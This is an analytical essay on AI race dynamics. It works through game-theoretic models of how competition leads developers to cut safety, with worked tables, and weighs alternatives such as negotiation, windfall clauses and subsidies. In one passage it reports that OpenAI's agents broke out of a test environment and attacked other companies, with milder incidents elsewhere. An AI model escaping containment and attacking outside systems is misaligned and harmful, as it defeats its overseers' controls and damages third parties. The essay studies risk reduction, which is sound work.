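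It also affects the arithmetic of overtaking, because the probabilities are linked. In the earlier example, dropping safeguards cut the total risk from 41% to 35% because two favorable assumptions both held: a safe victory always stopped the rival, and a rushed AI was only 25% likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose victory is decisive only after a sudden leap, which raises the risk from a rushed AI to 40%. Dropping safeguards then gives a total risk of 44%, and keeping them gives a lower total as long as they hold the risk from the developer's own AI below 20%. If progress is gradual instead, the risk from a rushed AI may stay at 25%, but a safe victory might stop the rival only half the time. In that case, keeping safeguards is slightly better, as the earlier calculation showed.

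Some people who want democracies to lead in AI do not accept that democracies have to race. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries slow down together, while export controls on chips protect the American lead and governments seek an agreement with China. This is an argument for having a lead and giving up some of it to improve safety. It supports dropping safeguards only if the lead cannot be kept any other way.

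Aschenbrenner's position is harder to answer. If he is right that falling behind would mean permanent rule by a dictatorship, a government might accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI to avoid it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, though they leave this difference out of their payoffs. People who disagree about that comparison will disagree about racing even if they agree on every probability. For the overtaking argument, however, domination by a rival matters only if it is itself a catastrophe.

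### How safe a careful developer is in a hurry

A developer that drops its safeguards must still be clearly safer than its rival. It could be safer because its researchers understand their models better, an advantage they keep when the company speeds up. It may also have better training methods that take no extra time. And if the rival's leaders think the dangers are imaginary, almost any developer that takes them seriously might be safer.

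But being careful largely means being willing to wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model by Carlsmith. Each developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. The developer runs tests to learn whether the frontier is about to move beyond the safety range. If it is, the developer has to hold the frontier back until safety research catches up.

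A developer that is racing can still run the tests, but it cannot act on a bad result without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. A rushed AI is therefore riskier than one developed carefully, and its developer knows less about how large the risk is.

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. The record of 2026 therefore does not divide developers neatly into careful and reckless ones. If even a company that stresses safety has such incidents with its safeguards in place, it has little reason to be confident about what would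 happen without them.

Developers also have a financial interest in thinking well of themselves. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the company ahead in the race is Amodei's own. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes its potential market as worth $30 trillion. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in front, but they also stand to make a great deal of money from that belief. Amodei replies to this kind of suspicion by writing that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. That record is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence of how safe its AI would be if it stopped making them.

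### Two developers that distrust each other

Several frontier developers exist because their founders did not trust earlier ones. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. A group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, one of them, writes that they thought the overall risk from AI could be lower with their company than without it. In 2023 Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

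Founders have reason to tell flattering stories about why they started a company, but Altman and Musk expressed their fears about Google in private emails that only later became public. This doesn't show that any of these people dropped safeguards out of distrust. But each new company, though meant to make AI safer, added another competitor to the race.

Distrust can be costly even if every developer is equally careful. The earlier calculation showed how two identical developers could raise the risk from 5% to 25% while each believed it was lowering it. To see where they go wrong, suppose that each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, and that a developer that drops its safeguards alone wins 80% of the time. As before, each one's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and a 25% chance without them, and only the winner's AI matters. The true risk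 is then:

| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 5% | 21% |
| **A drops safeguards** | 21% | 25% |

Whatever B does, total risk is lower if A keeps its safeguards. If both developers want the lowest total risk and judge each other correctly, neither should drop its safeguards, even if the other already has.

Suppose that A wrongly believes B has dropped its safeguards and is building an AI with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A calculates a total risk of 41% if it keeps its own safeguards and 37.5% if it drops them, so it drops them. B believes the same about A and does the same. Each can now see the other racing, which seems to confirm that it was right. But either could still lower the risk from 25% to 21% by restoring its own safeguards.

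A can make this mistake without being certain about B, but it should be close to certain before it drops its safeguards. If B really is that reckless, dropping them lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points. If B is a careful equal, dropping them raises the risk by 16 points, from 5% to 21%. Dropping safeguards therefore lowers the expected risk only if A is more than 82% sure that B is reckless. If a careful B would respond by dropping its own safeguards, the threshold rises to 85%. These thresholds depend on the numbers assumed, but racing against a careful rival will often add much more risk than racing against a reckless one removes.

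The Soviet Union made a mistake of this kind in the 1970s. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the Soviet Union assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history.

With more developers, a mistake becomes more likely. Suppose four careful developers each study the same rival, which is not reckless, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must race. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one races is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With ten developers, it is 65%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the one that takes it is usually the one that has most overestimated the need for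 it. In an AI race, the most alarmed developer may then force the others to speed up too. Rendall and colleagues mention a related form of the curse, in which developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the unilateralist's curse, suggest that an actor in this position should give weight to the fact that others have not acted. A developer that is alone in thinking it must race should suspect it has made a mistake. It might sometimes be right, for instance if it has seen evidence that the others have not, but it could then show them the evidence before acting on it. Developers that agree with each other can also be wrong. In the late 1950s many analysts wrongly believed in the missile gap because they were relying on the same poor intelligence.

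### Responses other than racing

A developer that rightly fears a rival may still have better options than racing. It could warn its government, share its safety research, negotiate with the rival or help it.

A warning is most useful when both companies are in the same country, because one law can then bind them both. It helps less against a foreign rival. Governments might deter such projects by threatening to sabotage any that came close to superintelligence, which proponents call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could allow more time for safety work. But they warn that it could lead to nuclear war if cyberattacks failed and missiles were the only option left. It would also become less effective as better algorithms let developers train powerful models without huge data centers.

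Rendall and colleagues think that the United States and China might cooperate on safety research even if they could not agree on limits, and whichever country finished first would then be more likely to know how to control its AI. But a reckless rival may not bother to use what it receives, so the most useful research to share is the kind that takes no extra time or computing power to apply.

Negotiation depends on whether each side can check the other's actions. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise without learning its military secrets. That makes a treaty on all AI unlikely to work, because civilian and military systems look alike and both are in wide use. A project to build superintelligence is easier to single out because it currently needs enormous data centers that satellites can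 see. This could change if developers learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

Lifland proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then go as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. So even against a committed racer, Lifland would drop time-consuming safeguards only as far as the lead required.

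In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

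This clause would not apply to a reckless rival, so it does not directly answer the overtaking argument. It is meant for two careful developers that might otherwise endanger everyone by racing. In the example above, a developer that joined forces with its equal and kept its safeguards would hold the risk at 5%. It would first have to recognize that the rival was careful, and the charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

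## How competition cuts safety in a single-round race

Real developers can trade a little safety for a little speed, rather than simply keeping or dropping their safeguards as in the examples so far. How much they trade depends on how close their rivals are. The standard model of this choice comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later published in *AI & Society* in 2016.

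### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' AI makes no difference, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

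A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in a disaster). The model leaves out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

Enmity can be high without hostility. If a company cares only about profit and the winner would drive it out of business, its enmity is 1, because it earns nothing whether the rival succeeds or destroys everything. If it could still make half of what the winner makes, its enmity is 0.5. A developer whose only goal is the lowest total risk of catastrophe has an enmity of 0, since it doesn't mind who wins as long as the winner is safe. The rational choice for a team in this model therefore depends on its goal, which enmity expresses as a number.

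### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team has a lead of D over the second. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D, because it has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions. Undercutting the leader therefore gives it slightly less than s − D. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It will let the leader win if

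(1 − e)s ≥ s − D

which simplifies to

s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it chooses D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second team's payoff if it lets the leader win | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second team's payoff if it undercuts | just under 0.8 | just under 0.2 | just under 0 |
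| **Chance of disaster** | **0%** | **60%** | **80%** |

If e is 0.5 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could get almost 0.4 by undercutting and 0.3 by holding back, so it would undercut.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same result and explain it briefly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also show that the second team chooses a safety level of (1 − e) times the leader's, which in the example is 0.2 when e is 0.5 and 0 when e is 1. At that level the second team's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it became any safer.

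These cuts to safety do not change who wins. If both teams chose complete safety, the leader would still win, and it would get 1 instead of 0.4 or 0.2. With e at 0.5, the second team would also get more, 0.5 instead of 0.2. But complete safety for both is not a Nash equilibrium, because the second team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8.

The model does not support the overtaking argument when the developer making it is behind. Such a team can win only by being less safe than the team it overtakes, so overtaking always raises the total risk. A leader, however, may lower the risk by cutting safety. If its rival takes no precautions and never will, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to stay in front. The chance of disaster is then about 80%, compared with 100% if the rival wins, so even a leader with no enmity should cut its safety.

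In the model, however, any two teams with the same s are equally dangerous, so it cannot represent a careful developer that would be safer than its rival at the same speed.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, with 1 as the upper limit in every case:

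| What each team knows | Safety level |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | D/e for the leader |

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that knows only its own capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability.

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. When each knows only its own, the stronger team feels secure, chooses a safety level of 0.95 and wins with a 5% chance of disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2, the same knowledge removes the danger, because the stronger team sees that it can win with complete safety and raises its level from 0.7 to 1.

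The average risk depends on which of these effects is larger. For two teams, the paper's formulas give:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. In the first row, a team without this knowledge that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing. By contrast, a team that knows it is 0.2 behind a fully safe leader can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting its safety by slightly more than 0.2.

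Public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones in the first row and safer in the third. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When they are public, even two very strong teams will take large risks if they are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

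In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to complete ignorance, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers are now closer to the case of public information, since anyone can compare their released models on the same tests, although they can still hide unreleased models.

### When luck matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how much a better score improves the odds of winning. A team 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

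Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because each cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes the race safer. In an example with two states and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if decisiveness (m) is above 6. When decisiveness is lower, the race is less predictable, and openness is safer because it discourages states that are far behind from gambling, while states that are close have less to gain from cutting corners.

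Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as it nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their fission results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it then spent far more on speed. If AI follows this pattern, publishing capabilities may reduce the risk early in the race and increase it near the end.

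Their other historical cases fit the model less well than they suggest. They blame secrecy for the American missile build-up but credit it with preventing a race over South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons. The cases differ in many other ways and were chosen as illustrations, so they do not test the theory.

Knowing that a rival is close is also different from having its research. Gan considers an idealized form of open source in which every developer immediately publishes its findings about capability. Nobody can then get ahead, and the developers slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases come late and leave some research out, and foreign rivals can use them too. But the result shows why Armstrong and colleagues can warn against revealing capabilities and also recommend sharing technology. A team that knows its rivals' capabilities can judge how much safety it must give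 up to win, while sharing technology reduces what it can gain by winning.

### More teams and a bigger reward for cutting corners

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. With µ at 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. If e is 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67%. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance rises from zero to 60%.

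As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this setting, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The parameter µ describes how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution, so when µ is 5, differences in capability can matter up to five times as much. With two teams, public capabilities and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% when µ is 1 to 19% when µ is 5. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equal and a tiny cut in precautions decides the race, so they take none. Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little about µ, which depends mainly on the technology. They can suggest only steering research towards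 methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

They also suggest merging teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

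Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on its danger reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few developers.

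Gan considers a case where each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed supply. The scenario is built so that three racing developers run a 75% risk of catastrophe. With two developers the risk falls to 53%, and with four it rises to 81%. Because the scenario's inputs are assumptions, the direction of the change means more than its size. Merging developers also concentrates power, a drawback that none of these models includes.

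### Laggards that gamble

In the original model, close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this can reverse if the race takes time. In their model, two states learn about a technology over many periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one it understands better. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without any danger.

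A state that is far behind and unlikely to succeed waits, because gambling would risk a disaster for little expected gain. A state that hates losing and is capable enough to win with a crude version may gamble at once. If that state catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race. Runners who are level may not dare to take a forbidden shortcut, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may see the shortcut as the only way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in a laboratory race.

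The two models give different results because the second team plays a different role in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team threatens to undercut the leader, so the leader gives up enough safety to keep it from winning. In the later model, no lead guarantees victory, so the laggard may deploy its dangerous version and succeed. The later model seems more realistic for a frontier developer a few months behind.

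The draft also finds that safety research can increase the total risk. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both do so at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. Research that reduced the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risks. If states already use their most dangerous versions, they cannot become less cautious, so further safety research lowers the risk. States are more likely to be in this position when enmity is high.

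### Sharing the prize

In the models that include enmity, lowering it never makes the race more dangerous, but a developer can't just decide to mind losing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a way to change what the developer stands to lose. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed earlier, companies promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which makes winning less valuable compared with losing.

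Let t be the share of the prize that the companies pledge, and let q be how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − t)/(1 − tq)

In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, and faces an 80% chance of disaster. If the companies pledge half the prize and value donations as much as their own profits, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 60%. If q is 0.4, enmity falls only to 0.625 and the chance of disaster to 68%. If q is 1, the clause has no effect, because the companies compete in the same way for a smaller prize.

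The companies would have to pledge about 87% of the prize to make the leader completely safe when q is 0.4. The leader would still gain by signing, because a certain win is worth more than a 20% chance of success even after it gives most of the prize away. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to about 0.65, and the second company's from 0 to about 0.52.

Bova and colleagues find that companies have the most reason to sign the clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause could be written to take effect only if every company signed, so that none could enjoy the extra safety without joining. Bova and colleagues also find that companies that sign before anyone is clearly ahead rarely want to withdraw after they learn each other's capabilities.

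But the winner might refuse to pay. A company with transformative AI and enormous profits might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce the pledge, and if its rivals expect this, the clause won't reduce the pressure to race. The clause also reduces only the enmity that comes from money. Musk's fear of Google's AI laboratory, for instance, was not about profits.

### Cheaper computing power for the careful developer

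A government might prefer to help the developer it trusts most. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The paper searches for equilibria numerically at many combinations of parameters, so its results are patterns across the cases tested, not proofs.

Making computing power more expensive for everyone improves safety only if safety becomes harder to achieve fast enough as performance improves. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. A higher price then makes identical developers safer only if doubling performance, with the same amount of safety work, more than halves the odds of avoiding disaster. Otherwise, the reduction in safety work outweighs the benefit of lower performance.

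A large enough subsidy for one developer can reduce the risk of disaster almost to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes that the favored developer wants to beat its rivals and gains nothing extra from reaching advanced AI sooner. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

Which developer to subsidize also depends on why one is more careful than the other. If one thinks safety is very hard and the other thinks it is trivial, subsidizing the first is safer, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only somewhat, subsidizing the more careful one often does harm. If the careful developer is more careful because it would suffer more from a disaster, it is often safer to subsidize its rival. A subsidy for the careful developer would push the reckless one to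 cut more corners. Subsidizing the reckless one instead relieves that pressure, and the careful one will not cut safety much even when it falls behind.

Jensen and colleagues point out that all the developers in their model value safety only because a disaster would deprive them of the prize or hurt them directly. A developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. Still, anyone who wants to support the more careful company has to consider how its rival will respond.

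### What a single round leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. The paper describes teams reaching the equilibrium through a series of small cuts, each in response to the last, but it calculates only the final safety levels. Because teams choose only once, the model doesn't allow a team to raise its safety after seeing a warning sign, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026, or to reward a rival for holding back.

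The risk of disaster can change greatly if the second team can respond to the leader's choice. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, as before, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the second team chooses 0, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader switched to complete safety and the second team could not react, the second team would win with no precautions and disaster would be certain. If the leader instead publicly committed to complete safety before the second team chose, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and would have no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would then be only slightly above 20%.

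That commitment would minimize total risk, but the leader would lose the race and its payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. The leader should therefore make it only if it cares more about minimizing total risk than about its own payoff. If enmity were 0.5, its payoff would be about 0.4 with or without the commitment. The result depends on the second team believing the promise and taking no more risk than it needs to win.

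When teams meet repeatedly, they can also make bargains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They need no outside enforcer if each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh let rival firms adjust their speed continuously, so that each can slow down for as long as the other does.

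## Why a catastrophe that would strike everyone may still fail to stop a race

A developer that causes a global catastrophe destroys itself too, so the risk of a bad enough catastrophe ought to make every developer stop. Nuclear deterrence seems to work this way, because more terrible retaliation gives everyone less reason to strike first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies similar reasoning to AI. Under its formula, a 1% chance of losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable if losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good.

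But "stable" means only that neither side would break a pause the other is keeping. A developer whose rival is already racing faces a different choice. Hunter Ash, in a post the essay quotes, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its ability to retaliate deters attack. But if superintelligence is dangerous in itself, he writes, making it and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with.

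### The value of waiting

Economists usually expect risk to slow investment. In real options theory, the chance to make an irreversible investment is itself valuable, and a company gives it up by investing. The more uncertain the technology, the more the company gains by waiting to learn whether it works. Competition reduces this gain but may not eliminate it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes earlier work on patent races in which rivals hold back together before they race.

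In an ordinary race, waiting is valuable partly because it protects a company from its rival's mistakes. If the rival launches too early and fails, it loses its investment, and the company that waited can learn from the failure. A shared hazard removes that protection, because the developer that waited suffers as much as the one that rushed.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models two identical states, though they could equally be companies. Each can deploy a powerful AI that is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π. If it fails, both sides lose D. Deploying costs I. The first to deploy ends the race, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

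Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore disappears when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player with no rival would apply a stricter test. It would deploy only if its expected payoff was above zero, which requires

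V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

If the winner takes everything (S = 0), any risk of catastrophe makes the second threshold higher than the first. Tan calls the gap between them the "suicide region", where each player deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose that I is 1, S is 0, V is 20 and the AI has an even chance of being safe:

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | V must exceed, to prefer leading | V must exceed, to expect a gain |
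|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −5 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | −41 | −50 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000 | −491 | −500 | 2 | 1,002 |

Leading is better than following by 9 in every row. In the first row, deploying is also worthwhile in itself. In the other two rows, the players are in the suicide region. This region grows with D because a worse catastrophe raises only the second threshold.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect peace, which is worth zero here. It compares −41 with 0 rather than with −50, so a larger D does deter it.

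### What the cancellation takes for granted

The result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan assumes that the rival accelerates by default and that nobody can deter it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both sides choose, and the shared harm cancels out only when the rival is already accelerating.

Under Tan's own payoffs, mutual waiting is also an equilibrium when D, the size of the catastrophe, is 100, because a player whose rival is certain to wait gets 0 by waiting and −41 by deploying. Suppose the player is unsure what its rival will do, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. The player should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 10% likely to wait. With D at 1,000, a 1% chance is enough. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only for a player that is certain its rival will deploy. If the player has even slight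 doubt, a large enough catastrophe can make waiting the better choice.

Tan cites the resignation of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 and American arguments that the United States must not let safety testing slow it down. These are signs of pressure to hurry, but they are weak evidence that a rival would deploy an AI if it thought the AI had a 50% chance of destroying it.

Another assumption is that the danger is the same whoever deploys first. If a player believes its AI is safer than its rival's, the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to race. Leading then has an extra benefit of D multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, a difference of one percentage point is worth 1, which equals the cost of deploying. Any larger difference would justify deploying even an AI with no commercial value. This is the most extreme form of the overtaking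 argument, and it oddly implies that the players most afraid of catastrophe race hardest.

The same term can also favor restraint. In the example with D at 100, if haste leaves a player's AI 40% likely to be safe while the rival's is 50% likely, leading is worse than following by 3. Exact cancellation is a special case between favoring a race and favoring restraint, and the term may well favor restraint for a developer that has to drop its safeguards to be first.

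Tan also assumes that the first deployment ends the race. The author's reply to a reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that if the loser's AI can cause a catastrophe too, restraint may be best whatever the rival does. In the example, two separate AIs that each have an even chance of failing carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, and staying out cuts it to 50%. If each player has an even chance of winning the prize, and the prize is worth something only if both AIs are safe, staying out is better once D is above 6.

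Finally, the pressure depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower got half the value, nobody would gain by leading. A penalty that falls only on the leader also reduces the pressure, because it lowers only the leader's payoff. In the example, a loss of 20 for the leader if its AI fails raises the first threshold from 2 to 22, so the leader would not deploy an AI worth 20. Since nobody could collect such a penalty after an existential catastrophe, Tan suggests a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both players, the penalty would have to be 2D, which Tan admits is more than anyone could post as a deposit.

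Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to measures like these. If it only convinces everyone that D is larger, D still cancels, and developers that think they are safer than their rivals will speed up. An accident that hurts the developer itself can slow it, because private losses don't cancel. OpenAI, for example, paused its training after the breach in 2026.

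### Three sources of pressure

Tan's players choose only when to deploy. Gan asks how fast developers will go in the meantime, and divides the pressure to race into three parts:

- **Discounting:** profits are worth more if they come sooner.
- **The hazard imposed on others:** a developer counts the danger to itself but not the danger to its rivals.
- **The contest:** arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

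In the main scenario, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The scenario begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Waiting has value in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. One more year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

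Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

A month of delay reduces a racing developer's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. The delay also makes catastrophe less likely, but that benefit is split equally among three developers, and each counts only its own share. A developer will therefore accept the delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A 1% cut here means that everyone's chance of survival rises by about a hundredth of its value. If the three developers acted as one, a cut of 0.25% would be enough.

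Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25, the hazard imposed on others for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Gan then removes these pressures separately:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each developer counts the whole hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
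| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the developers already count the whole hazard, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the developers' neglect of part of the hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

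The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard imposed on others matters slightly more than the contest does.

These shares also depend on Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two pressures don't explain, including any cause the model leaves out. For example, if real developers race because they underestimate the danger, the calibration would attribute their haste to the prize. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard imposed on others are enough to push developers past the 50% mark without the contest.

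With Gan's numbers, a moderate advantage is enough to produce a fast race. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. Tan's result, by contrast, relies on the winner taking nearly everything.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies voluntarily committed to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model each developer gains as much from speed as before, and the race doesn't slow.

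The audits could still reduce the risk by getting developers to do more safety work. Suppose every developer raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. If they kept racing and put all the rest into capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

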